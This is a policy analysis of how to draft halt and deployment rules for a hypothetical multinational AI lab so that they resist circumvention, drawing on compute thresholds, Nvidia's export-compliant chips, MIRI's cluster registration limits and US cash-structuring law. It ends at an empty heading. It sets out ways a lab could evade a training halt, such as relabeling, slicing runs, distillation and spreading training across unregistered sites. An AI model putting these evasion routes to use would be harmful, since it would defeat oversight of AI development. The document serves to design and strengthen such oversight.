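# Anti-circumvention drafting for rules on halting and deploying AI systems

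## What circumvention means for a halt and for a deployment rule

Anti-circumvention rules are legal provisions that keep people from escaping another rule by changing the form of what they do. Tax codes, export controls, banking law and drug law all contain them, because people in each field learned to carry on a forbidden activity under another name or in smaller pieces. A halt and a deployment rule for artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem. A halt is a binding decision that a defined set of AI development activities must stop for a time. A deployment rule makes the release of an AI model depend on a vote. Deployment means making a model available for use beyond building and testing it, though lawyers could dispute where building and testing end.

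Either rule could appear in a national statute or a treaty. The problem is clearest in a joint lab, an AI developer that several states own and govern under one agreement. No such lab exists, but a few writers have drafted designs for one or for something close to it, and those designs generally make it easier to halt a system than to deploy it.

### Training, compute and the running example

A large AI model consists of numbers called parameters, often hundreds of billions of them, and the arithmetic that uses them to turn an input into an output. A training run is any computing process that changes the parameters. Developers begin with pre-training, a long run on a very large body of text and other data that gives the model its general abilities. Post-training follows, and includes fine-tuning on smaller, specially prepared datasets and reinforcement learning, in which the developer scores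 the model's outputs and adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

There is no sharp border between the two training stages. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) note in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* that both rely on the same basic operations and differ only in the amount of training, the type of data and the effects. The border also matters more than it used to because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, general-purpose systems increasingly owe their improvements to techniques that developers apply after the initial training. A halt that covered only pre-training would miss these gains. Even a halt on all training would miss some of them, because one technique the Report includes is letting a model use more computing power while it generates an answer, which does not change the model's parameters.

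Developers measure training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is one step of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) contain a simple formula for the total:

C = N · L · H · U

N is the number of chips, L the duration of the run in seconds, H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and U the average share of that speed that the chips reach. The Commission uses a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second for Nvidia's H100 and assumes 50% utilisation. On those figures, 10,000 H100s need a little over 23 days to perform 10^25 FLOP.

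A compute threshold is an amount of training computation above which a rule applies. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP) counts as having "high-impact capabilities" unless its provider can show otherwise, and its provider must then do more to assess and reduce risk. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 set reporting duties for models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP until it was revoked in January 2025. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California nonprofit, has drafted an international agreement that includes compute limits. Legislators like the measure because more training computation tends to produce a more capable model, and because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins, though the European Commission calls training computation an imperfect proxy for capability.

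Suppose a joint lab has these rules. A halt requires a simple majority, and during a halt nobody may train a model above 10^25 FLOP. Deployment requires two-thirds of the votes, whether or not a halt is in effect.

The figure of 10^25 is low by current standards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models, had identified 33 publicly disclosed models at or above it by mid-2025, and estimated that xAI's Grok-3 took 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. The halt would therefore stop the pre-training of a new frontier model, but its effect on a model the lab already has is much less certain. Suppose the lab wants to post-train a model of Grok-3's size with another 9 × 10^24 FLOP, about 2% of the computation already used to train it. The words "train a model above 10^25 FLOP" can be read in two ways. The run is legal if only new computation counts, but if everything since the start of pre-training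 counts, the model was over the limit before the halt began and any further training is illegal.

### What the two clauses have to settle

The drafters of a halt have to fix four things: the activity, the amount, the actor and the time.

The activity is harder to define than the word "training" suggests. Developers often use one model to write synthetic data (artificial text) for training another, and they also spend computation on evaluations and small experiments. The Commission counts the computation used to produce synthetic data, including discarded samples, unless the data is publicly accessible. It excludes evaluations, as well as exploratory research that improves a model only through what people learn from it. Excluding such research is reasonable in a law that classifies finished models, but in a halt it would let the lab run every experiment it needs to be ready to train a better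 model as soon as the halt ends. A halt may also cover only one kind of training, as when OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning in the summer of 2026.

Drafters have to decide whether to limit the amount of compute per run, per model or for the lab as a whole, and how much error to tolerate. The Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the reported figure. At that tolerance, a run that the lab reports at 8 × 10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is above a limit of 10^25 FLOP.

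The body that a halt names may not be the one that trains the AI. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill drafted a treaty for a joint lab, in the appendix to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). (MacAskill defines AGI, artificial general intelligence, as an AI that does essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people do.) In his design, the organisation contracts one or more companies to do the development. A halt that bound only "the organisation" would therefore not cover the companies that run the training.

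If a training run has used 7 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of the vote and is planned to reach 3 × 10^25, the halt needs to specify whether that run counts as crossing the threshold. The AI Act takes planned compute into account in its notification rule, which requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the Act's threshold. A halt needs a similar provision, and it also needs an end date or a rule about who may lift it.

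A deployment rule raises different questions under the same four headings. The activity could be paid access over the internet, a free preview, the lab's own staff using the model to write code, or handing over the model's parameters (its "weights"). The amount might be a number of users, if drafters decide that use by ten outside testers still counts as testing. The actor might be a ministry in a member state that received a copy for evaluation and then started using it. On time, somebody has to decide whether one vote to deploy a model also covers next month's improved version. MacAskill treats deploying a model and releasing its weights as separate decisions, which helps. He defines "safe", "secure", "beneficial" and "AGI" in his preamble, but not "deploy".

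### Why unequal voting rules reward relabeling

MacAskill's draft allocates votes by equity. The United States holds 52% and the eight other founding members hold 15% between them. Another 10% goes to countries in good standing, and later investors can buy the remaining 23%, though companies among them get no vote. Major decisions need two-thirds of the vote share, and all others need a majority.

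MacAskill's list of nine major decisions includes "when to deploy a model" but not stopping a training run. A halt would therefore need only a simple majority, which the United States has alone. This is an inference from the draft, and a lawyer could contest it. MacAskill introduces the list with the word "include", so it may be open-ended, and it does contain enforcement of the organisation's agreements. Two-thirds of the votes must also agree on a "responsible scaling policy", a plan that ties further development to safety measures, and a halt might well come under that policy. In the proposal that accompanies the draft, leaders of all founding members also have access to kill switches in the datacenters, so a halt might not need a vote.

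If the inference holds, any bloc with more than half of the votes but less than two-thirds has a reason to care what a proposal is called. The United States would be in that position from the first day, 14.7 percentage points short of a major decision, and the other founders' combined 15% would be just enough to close the gap. For example, a bloc with 55% that wants a new model in use at forty hospitals would lose a vote to deploy it but win a vote to extend the research phase to those hospitals.

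Opponents of a release can also get around the rule, by calling a restriction a halt. Suppose two-thirds of the votes approved a model last year, and a bloc with 55% now wants to bar customers from using it for legal advice. Changing the deployment decision takes two-thirds, but a halt takes only a simple majority, so the bloc could use a halt to undo part of what a supermajority decided. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) describes a version of this risk in a design for a lab under the US government alone. Any worried member of the technical staff could stop a training run there, but resuming it, or putting a new model to use inside the project, would take a supermajority of the board. Because somebody might use this power to sabotage the project under cover of a safety concern, she proposes requiring more senior approval the longer the pause lasts,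 beginning at about an hour.

It is hard to know how strong the incentive would be in practice, but Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites, offers a useful precedent. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) recounts that the United States started in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and that fourteen kinds of important decision needed a further 12.5 percentage points from other members. For some of those decisions, the extra requirement fell to 8.5 points after 60 days without agreement. American officials therefore had good reason to care whether a question belonged to the fourteen. Yet members took most decisions unanimously, which suggests that such incentives can have little effect while members want roughly the same thing. Members voting on whether to halt a frontier training run would probably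 want different things.

Drafters could remove the incentive for circumvention by giving halts and deployments the same voting threshold, but this would make releases easier or halts harder. There is a decent argument for keeping the thresholds different. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for decisions that the board can reverse and supermajorities for those it may be unable to reverse. A paused run can resume, but nobody can recall model weights once the public has copied them. If the thresholds stay different, "halt" and "deployment" need definitions that do not depend on what a proposer calls the decision on the agenda.

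### Circumvention, violation and ordinary compliance

Circumvention means arranging an activity so that it falls outside a rule's wording but still achieves what the rule was meant to prevent or control. It sits between breaking a rule and obeying it, a distinction for which tax lawyers have the best-developed vocabulary. Tax evasion breaks the law, usually by concealment, as when a shopkeeper leaves half of her sales out of the books. Tax avoidance conceals nothing and complies with the law's wording, but it relies on an arrangement that makes little sense except as a way around the tax. Acceptable planning also lowers the bill, but it uses a choice the legislature deliberately offered, such as paying into a tax-exempt pension. Evasion cases mainly require finding out the facts. In avoidance cases, the taxpayer and the tax authority may agree on every fact and still disagree about the law,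 because the line between avoidance and planning depends on what the legislature wanted.

The joint lab can do the equivalent of each. If it trains a model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP during the halt, it violates the rule, whether openly or on an unreported cluster. Inspectors would help here, but better definitions would not help much. If it declares three runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP each, all on the same model, it is avoiding the rule. If it moves its chips to safety testing, or trains a small model that really is less capable, it has changed its behavior as the halt was meant to make it do, and nobody should want to punish it.

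Honest disagreement about what a rule means is different from circumvention. Pistillo and Villalobos found that Executive Order 14110 left it unclear whether fine-tuning counted towards the 10^26 threshold. A developer who left fine-tuning out of its total in 2024 may simply have read the text differently from the government, which calls for a clearer text or an official ruling. It would look more like circumvention if the developer had planned one long run, read the order, and then relabelled the second half as fine-tuning.

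Some cases are difficult even when everybody is candid. Suppose the lab's engineers find a training method three times as efficient, and during the halt they use 9 × 10^24 FLOP to build a model that would earlier have taken 2.7 × 10^25. This defeats a halt meant to freeze capabilities, but it is allowed under one meant to set a ceiling that inspectors can check, with efficiency gains accepted beneath it. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom Pistillo and Villalobos quote, objects to the AI Act's threshold because it gives providers a reason to get under the number without making their models any less dangerous. The text of the halt should state the threshold's purpose, because a court would otherwise have little to go on in such a case.

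### Four moves and the techniques against them

Relabeling means giving a regulated activity the name of an unregulated one without changing what is done. For example, a lab under a halt could train an existing model on trillions of words of new general text and log the work as "fine-tuning". Pistillo and Villalobos call this disguised model retraining. It is easy to do because an engineer would run much the same code for retraining as for fine-tuning.

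Slicing means dividing one regulated activity into parts that each fall below a threshold. For example, the three declared runs of 4 × 10^24 FLOP total 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Each run is correctly named and, taken alone, is legal under a per-run limit.

A developer can also switch to a method that the text does not name, such as distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually larger, model. During the halt, the lab could distill a large model it already has into a smaller one using far less than 10^25 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos cite data in which the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60% less training computation, and the European Commission does not require developers to count the computation used for the parent model. The lab could also leave its existing model's parameters unchanged and let it compute for longer on each question. Pistillo and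 Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more computation on answers usually lets a developer get the same performance with about a hundredth of the training computation.

The fourth move is to hand the work to another entity. A contractor, or a university in one of the member states, does the training that the lab is barred from doing, using the lab's data and perhaps some of its staff on leave. The lab takes the model back when the halt ends.

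Lawyers in other fields have developed techniques against all four.

| Technique | How it works | Main target |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregation rule | Counts several separate acts, items or owners as one | Slicing; moving work to a related entity |
| Substance-over-form test | Classifies an act by what it does, whatever its name or legal shape | Relabeling; transfers that exist only on paper |
| Purpose-based definition | Turns on what an activity is for | Relabeling, above all of releases as research |
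| Catch-all clause | Extends a rule to unlisted activities that fit a general description | Substitution |
| Permitted list | Allows the listed activities and forbids the rest, or makes them subject to approval | Substitution |
| General anti-avoidance clause | Denies the benefit of an arrangement that somebody made to defeat a rule's purpose | Moves that the more specific rules miss |

Moves and techniques match less neatly than a table suggests, partly because a lab can combine moves. For example, five contractors might each train for a week and call it testing. A technique can also push people from one move to another. A permitted list deals well with substitution, because it forbids by default any method the drafters didn't think of. But if "safety evaluation" is almost the only item on the list, everyone in the lab who wants to save a training run has a reason to call it a safety evaluation.

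## Hardware thresholds and designs that stay just below them

The best-documented case of a company designing around an AI rule concerns chips rather than models. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department's export-control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2022), restricted exports to China of advanced chips used to train AI. The main control applied only to chips that reached both a threshold for processing performance and a threshold of 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) for interconnect, the links through which a chip exchanges data with other chips. Interconnect speed matters because developers train a large model on thousands of chips together, and slow links leave the chips waiting for one another's results.

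By early November, Chinese computer sellers were advertising a new Nvidia chip, the A800. *Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets US export controls* (Reuters, 2022) described it as the first reported effort by a US company to create an advanced processor for China under the new rules. According to Tech Monitor, the A800 had the same processing performance as Nvidia's A100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. Nvidia said the chip could not be programmed to exceed the limit. Nvidia then slowed the links on its newer H100 to make the H800, which had about half the H100's transfer rate, according to Fudzilla's *Nvidia modifies H100 to sell it to China*.

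Tom's Hardware reports that by late 2023, Chinese companies were training on the H800 without significant problems despite its slower links. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the Bureau of Industry and Security similarly found that some chips outside its 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable" training capability.

Nvidia acted legally and openly. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) describes the chips as legal designs below the thresholds. The case resembles tax avoidance because the chips complied with the rule but still gave buyers most of what the Bureau wanted to keep from them. The rule's weakness was that it joined its two limits with "and", so it covered only chips that reached both. Nvidia could stay outside the control by missing either limit, and it chose the one that required less sacrifice.

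### Total processing performance and performance density

In October 2023 the Bureau dropped the interconnect limit and introduced two new measures. The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed, in trillions per second, at multiplying two numbers and adding a third. The factor of 2 is there because the industry usually counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in the longer of the two numbers being multiplied. Including bit length puts chips that work with short numbers on the same scale as chips that work with long ones. For example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers and one that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers both have a TPP of 4,800.

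The definition, which the Bureau of Industry and Security restated in *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), leaves manufacturers little room to understate a chip's score. If a chip has different scores at different bit lengths, the highest counts. The exporter must also add up all the processing units on the chip, so describing one chip as several processors doesn't lower the score.

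The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by "applicable die area". A die is the piece of silicon that carries a chip's circuits, and the Bureau measures its area in square millimetres. Only logic dies with modern, non-planar transistors count, so a manufacturer can't lower the density by adding cheap, older silicon.

A datacenter chip is controlled if its total processing performance (TPP) is at least 4,800, whatever its performance density. The limit falls to 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and to 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. The H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,840 (990 × 16), more than three times the highest limit.

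Within weeks, Tom's Hardware's *No, Nvidia Isn't Breaking GPU Sanctions Against China, Says Analyst* published specifications for three rumoured new Nvidia chips for China, the H20, L20 and L2. Samples were due in November 2023 and production in December. The H20 uses the same type of die as the H100, and its published figures imply an area of about 816 square millimetres. That area can also be used to calculate the H100's density.

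| Chip | TPP | Performance density | TPP limit at that density |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,840 | about 19 | 1,600 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 2,400 |
| L20 | 1,912 | 3.13 | 2,400 |
| L2 | 1,544 | 5.2 | 1,600 |

The H20's performance was 1.3% below the limit for its density, and its density was about 9% below the level at which that limit would have dropped to 1,600. The L20 was further below its performance limit, but its density was only 2% below 3.2, the level at which it would have been controlled. The L2's performance was 3.5% below 1,600. The analysis firm SemiAnalysis described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line".

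The Bureau's new measures were a good guide to how well a chip trains models but a poor guide to how well it runs them. The H20 has only 15% of the H100's processing performance, which makes it much weaker for training, so the new measures did far more than the old interconnect limit. But Nvidia gave the H20 an interconnect of 900 GB/s, well above the limit that the Bureau had just abolished, and memory that transfers 4,000 GB/s, which neither new measure took into account. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the think tank IFP, explains that memory speed usually matters more than processing speed when a developer runs a finished model. SemiAnalysis reported that one of the three chips ran language models over 20% faster than the H100.

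### How density deals with splitting

The Bureau added density because a buyer could otherwise replace one large chip with several small ones of the same combined power. If an H100 could be divided without losses and the only limit were a TPP of 4,800, four quarter-size chips with a TPP of 3,960 each would be legal. The density rule prevents this because cutting a chip reduces its performance and area in the same proportion. Each quarter would still have a density of about 19, so its TPP limit would be 1,600 instead of 4,800. The manufacturer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces, with a TPP of 1,584 each, to get below that limit.

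A density threshold thus makes splitting more expensive but does not rule it out. Ten small chips take more packaging, wiring and power than four. A chipmaker can instead keep the die large and accept low performance, as Nvidia did with the H20, which uses nearly seven times as much advanced silicon as the H100 for each unit of processing performance. That silicon is expensive, and the factories that make it have limited capacity.

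The one deliberate gap is an exemption for chips below a TPP of 4,800 that their makers neither design nor market for datacenters. Tom's Hardware reports that exporters could not send Nvidia's L4, a datacenter chip with a TPP of 1,936, to China, while a gaming card with the same score was unrestricted. Renaming a chip would not be enough to qualify it for the exemption, because a Commerce Department official said the government would look at a chip's technical characteristics even if its maker did not market it for datacenters.

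### The chip rules in late 2026

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips are controlled. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026), updated in June, still refers to the same category of advanced chips, and the regulations as of late August require exporters to state each item's total processing performance, as defined by BIS. The H20 is below the thresholds but has also needed a license since 2025, because the government used a separate catch-all power.

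The treatment of chips above the limits has changed more. Until January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security presumed that it would refuse a license to export them to China. Under its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), it reviews applications case by case for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s. These include Nvidia's H200, an H100 with more and faster memory. The H200 has over six times the H20's processing power, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. The revision greatly relaxes the policy, but its drafting makes it harder to design around than the rules of 2022 and 2023.

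For one thing, it measures memory bandwidth, which the H20 had in abundance. It also covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when the Bureau published the rule, so a company gains nothing by designing a new chip to fit the limits. An applicant must explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Finally, the combined TPP of a product's exports to China may not exceed half of the combined TPP that its maker has shipped to American customers. The earlier limits applied to each chip but did not cap the number of chips. This is a serious weakness because, as IFP points out, buyers can network weaker chips into a cluster with whatever total performance they can afford.

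### MIRI's repair of its own draft

A limit on clusters can have the same kind of gap. The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require owners to register every "covered chip cluster", and monitors would then watch these clusters for forbidden training. The original definition covered any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s (a total TPP of 253,440). Chips counted as one set if they were in the same place, if the links between their host machines had a combined speed above 25 gigabits per second, or if they were networked to work together.

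The website If Anyone Builds It explains the limit of 16 H100s in its notes on a draft treaty. With 8-bit arithmetic and 50% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about a week to perform 10^22 FLOP, where the draft's oversight of training begins, and about two years to reach 10^24, where training becomes illegal. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in mid-2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the limit by accident. If the limit were much lower, inspectors would also find it harder to locate clusters.

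MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026) describes a loophole in which somebody spreads one large training run over many small sites, each below the registration limit. The definition already prohibited this because it covered any chips networked to work together, but an inspector who found a single site would have had trouble proving that it belonged to something larger. MIRI had relied on ordinary internet connections being too slow for such training, but its further research suggested that this assumption was unsafe.

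Under the amendment, which is only a few words long, a cluster now counts if its "computing capacity or accelerator memory" exceeds that of 16 H100s, which for memory means 1,280 gigabytes. According to MIRI, this nearly doubles the cost of training a frontier-scale model on unregistered hardware and requires five times as many sites, because each site can hold fewer chips. More sites also mean more people who might report the operation and more places for inspectors to find. These estimates are rough because they come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried. MIRI has released only a summary of the work.

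Memory made a difference for the H20, whose processing power Nvidia had reduced to satisfy one regulator. In computing capacity, 107 H20s equal just under 16 H100s, so the original definition, which measured only processing power, would have left them unregistered. But each H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory, so only 13 fit within 1,280 gigabytes.

### What makes a measure hard to game

Nvidia made the A800 by cutting the A100's interconnect by a third, and lost little that customers cared about. To get the H20 under the 2023 limits, it had to remove 85% of the H100's processing performance. A good measure is one that chip designers cannot reduce without also losing the capability the regulator is worried about. The H20 was weak at training but strong at running models, so a joint lab that wanted to restrict both would need a separate measure for each.

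A second measure helps if the drafter joins it to the first with "or". In the 2022 rule, the interconnect limit made the control easier to escape, because a chip had to reach both limits. MIRI's memory limit makes escape harder, because exceeding either figure is enough to trigger the control.

A hardware limit could support the joint lab's limit of 10^25 FLOP. Suppose that during a six-month halt the lab may use no more than 500 H100s for all work that changes a model's parameters. At 50% utilisation, and at the doubled speed of 8-bit arithmetic, those chips would need about 234 days to perform 10^25 FLOP. The lab could not reach 10^25 FLOP before the halt ended, even if it called its runs fine-tuning or testing, or divided them into twenty parts. This only works if somebody can check which chips are used for this work, but counting chips in a known datacenter is easier than judging whether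 an engineer has described a run honestly.

It also helps if someone other than the regulated party can check the second measure. Since 2025, a chip factory has had to presume that any advanced logic chip it exports exceeds the strictest limits, unless an approved designer vouches for the chip's performance or the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The factory or an approved packaging company can vouch for the transistor count, and the factory can estimate it from the die area and manufacturing process without relying on the customer.

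Even a well-chosen measure needs prompt revision. The A800 was on sale about a month after the 2022 rule, but the Bureau took a year to respond. Nvidia planned samples of the H20 within weeks of the 2023 rule, but the license requirement for it came only in 2025. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* estimates that in 2024, between those two dates, China legally received roughly one million Nvidia chips, most of them versions Nvidia had cut down to fit under the limits.

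The Bureau is fast by the standards of government. It can put an interim rule into force before inviting comments, and it defended this in 2023 by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile equipment. But companies complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a small group of specialists could fully understand it, and that they had too little time to prepare.

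A treaty that needs every member's consent to change a threshold would be much slower than the Bureau. The draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It has its own agency revise the cluster definition. A joint lab could similarly let a technical body lower a threshold at once but require a members' vote to raise it. The members would have to trust that body, since lowering a threshold during a halt extends the halt to more work.

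### The dispute over compute thresholds

Nvidia had to degrade its chips to fit below a hardware threshold, but a developer who finds a better algorithm can get below a threshold on training compute without giving up anything. This is the policy writer Dean Ball's main objection to compute thresholds in Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective*. Some American banking rules apply above a certain size, and banks generally want to grow despite them. But computation is an expense, so developers would try to use less of it even without regulation, and a threshold gives them another reason to do so.

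Ball mentions a Cohere model that outperformed the original GPT-4 a year later with about one-eighteenth as many parameters. He thinks this leaves the regulator with two bad options. If it raises the threshold as the largest models grow, smaller developers soon reach the same capabilities without oversight. If it leaves the threshold alone, more and more of the industry comes under rules written for a few companies.

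The computation needed for a given level of capability falls each year at an uncertain rate, and *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates ranging from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60. Suppose a joint lab's halt lasts a year and a model takes 10^25 FLOP to train at the start. By the end, reaching the same capability would take about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP on the low estimate and 1.7 × 10^23 on the high one. A fixed compute threshold would therefore block very different levels of capability in the two cases.

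Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, agree that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk, but they do not regard efficiency gains as circumvention. With a given algorithm and model design, less training generally produces a less capable model, so a developer who trains less to stay under the threshold has usually reduced the risk too. They mainly argue that regulators should use the threshold only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve attention. Evaluations of those models then help determine which precautions are necessary. Direct estimates of risk or capability would be better proxies, but a regulator cannot obtain them before training starts.

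Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that without some threshold, a regulator relying on capability tests would have to require them for every new model, including thousands that obviously pose no danger, and that the largest companies could afford this much more easily than startups.

This is a convincing defence of the EU's AI Act, where crossing the threshold adds duties but forbids nothing. It is a weaker defence of a halt, where the threshold itself determines what is prohibited and there is no second stage to catch a dangerous model below it or permit a harmless one above it. MIRI's draft deals with efficiency by restricting research that would undermine the threshold, which goes much further than most governments would accept today. Barnett concedes that enforcing such restrictions across borders may be difficult.

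Drafters could instead add a capability test to the halt. Transformer notes that versions of SB 1047, a California bill, covered models above a compute threshold and also models with similar capabilities, a solution it calls "a bit of a fudge". A joint lab would use the compute limit to decide which runs to stop on the day of the vote, and the capability test to extend the halt to any smaller model that turned out to match the larger ones. However, the lab could test a model only after at least partly training it. It could then stop work on the model, but Barnett argues that it may be infeasible to prove to other states that every copy is gone.

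## How other laws add up divided transactions

A lab can get around a compute limit by using better algorithms or by splitting one large training run into several small ones. People have divided cash deposits, export orders, shareholdings, company sales and peat bogs in much the same way, and lawmakers have responded with aggregation rules, which count the parts together.

The drafter of such a rule must decide what to add up, over what period, what must link two acts before they count together, whether it matters that someone divided the activity on purpose, and what happens when the total crosses the line. A poor choice on one point can make the whole rule ineffective. For example, a rule that adds up everything a customer does in a day is of little use against a customer who spreads the activity over several days.

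### Cash reports and the crime of structuring

US banks must report cash transactions above $10,000 to the Treasury. Without an aggregation rule, a customer with $18,000 could avoid a report by making two deposits of $9,000. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows they are by or on behalf of the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one bank, and money deposited over a weekend counts on the next business day. The bank adds up cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day does not trigger a report.

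This rule depends on what the bank knows, whatever the customer's motives, so a bank with poor records might claim that it never noticed the connection. The casino version, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1021.313*, makes that claim harder because a casino counts as knowing about linked transactions if any of its employees learned of them at work, including from its books and logs.

Customers can also divide cash transactions among several companies. *Currency Transaction Report Aggregation for Businesses* (2012), from FinCEN, the Treasury bureau in charge of these reports, gives banks guidance on businesses with a common owner. FinCEN had already ruled on a person who owned three incorporated businesses, each with its own tax number and accounts, and regularly used one business's money to pay the others' expenses. Setting up three companies does not automatically give their owner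 three separate $10,000 reporting thresholds.

Other cash rules use periods longer than one business day. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), a business such as a car dealer must add up cash payments for the same or related transactions over 12 months and report within 15 days of the payment that takes the total above $10,000. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 1010* normally counts the cash a traveller carries across the border in one calendar day, but it counts cash carried over "one or more days" if the traveller's purpose is to evade the report. This keeps the rule simple for ordinary travellers while still covering those who spread the cash over several days to evade it.

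In 1986 Congress also created a separate crime for bank customers called structuring, which means breaking up a transaction to evade a bank's reporting duty. The ban applies no matter how long the customer spreads out the transactions or how many banks they use. But prosecutors have to prove something about the customer's state of mind, and courts disagreed about how much they had to prove.

### Ratzlaf v. United States

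In October 1988, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in a Nevada casino. According to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ratzlaf et ux. v. United States* (1994), he came back a week later with $100,000 in cash and learned that the casino would have to report any cash payment above $10,000. The casino could accept a cashier's check without a report, and it lent him a limousine and an employee to take him to local banks. Ratzlaf bought checks for $9,500 each from different banks and paid off $76,000 of the debt. The same-day rule did not trigger a report because it adds up transactions at one bank, and each bank knew only about its own check.

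A jury convicted Ratzlaf of structuring. He admitted dividing the payment to avoid the reports, but argued that the government also had to prove he knew this was illegal. The ban on structuring required only a "purpose of evading" the report, but the penalties, set out in another section, applied to people who broke the law "willfully". The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that "willfully" had to add a further requirement, so prosecutors had to prove that a defendant knew structuring was unlawful.

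The majority also thought that people could have fairly innocent reasons for structuring. A shopkeeper might bring $9,500 to the bank twice a week because she worries that a report would lead to a tax audit. Others might fear that a report would attract burglars. The Court recalled its own example from 1873, when checks of $20 or more carried a two-cent duty and a careful person could legally pay a $20 debt with two $10 checks.

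Justice Harry Blackmun, writing for the four dissenters, replied that anyone convicted of structuring already knows that the law regulates large cash payments, and that ignorance of the law is normally no excuse. Ten of the eleven federal appeals courts to consider the question had already taken the same view.

According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, prosecutors had to drop many pending cases after the decision because investigators had generally not collected evidence that suspects knew structuring was illegal. Courts also applied the decision retroactively and received a flood of petitions from people who had already been convicted. Eight months after the ruling, Congress removed "willfully" from the structuring offense, so prosecutors now have to prove only that the defendant acted for the purpose of evading the report. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions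 to evade reporting requirement prohibited* sets a maximum sentence of five years, or ten if the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in 12 months.

A drafter can therefore require no intent at all, a purpose of staying under the limit, or knowledge that doing so is illegal. Requiring knowledge is risky. The majority in Ratzlaf believed that juries could infer it from a defendant's behavior, but this did not help in cases where investigators had already finished their work. Requiring only a purpose also has a drawback, since the shopkeeper who splits up honest money to stay under the limit now commits a crime. The government conceded this when it argued the case.

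A law can set different standards for different consequences. Even before 1994, the government could seize money involved in structuring without proving that anyone had acted willfully. Rules for a halt could likewise stop divided work whatever the lab's motives, but punish people only if they divided it on purpose.

It is hard to tell whether the ban reduced structuring. Blackmun described evasion before 1986 as "rampant", which can't be compared numerically with later years. TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions, lists four convictions under the structuring section in fiscal year 2026. The number may be low because few people structure their deposits, because prosecutors rarely bring the charge, or because TRAC counts only some of the cases that include it.

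### Export orders and the yearly cap

US exporters can send small amounts of some controlled goods to most countries without a license. Each category of goods has a value limit per order. Tucker Arensberg's *The LVS License Exception* gives the example of equipment with a limit of $5,000. An exporter with an order for $9,000 has a reason to split it into two orders for $4,500.

The Bureau of Industry and Security forbids exporters to split an order that exceeds the value limit into smaller orders or shipments. Exporters may divide an order within the limit into several shipments, because doing so gains them nothing. Neither exporters nor their customers may "structure or adjust" orders to fit the limit, a rule that covers customers who place small orders from the start. Exporters can't reduce an order's value by subtracting the uncontrolled parts of a product, and they must use the market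 price if it is higher than the selling price.

These bans work only if someone recognises that two orders were really one. The exception therefore also has a yearly cap, which is easier to enforce and limits the damage even when a divided order goes undetected. Exports of one category of goods to one customer may not exceed twelve times the order limit in a calendar year, or $60,000 in Tucker Arensberg's example. Dividing the goods into more orders or sending them through several intermediaries does not raise the cap.

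Its weak point is that it counts by calendar year. A customer could order $60,000 of equipment in December and another $60,000 in January, all in orders of $5,000. The bans on structuring might cover this, but then the Bureau would again have to prove that the orders belonged together. A cap that applied to any 12-month period would not have this problem.

Exporters who use the exception do not apply for a license, so the Bureau does not see their orders in advance and cannot easily measure how many people divide them. The cap also applies to each customer separately, which gives a buyer a reason to set up a second company.

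### Adding up owners

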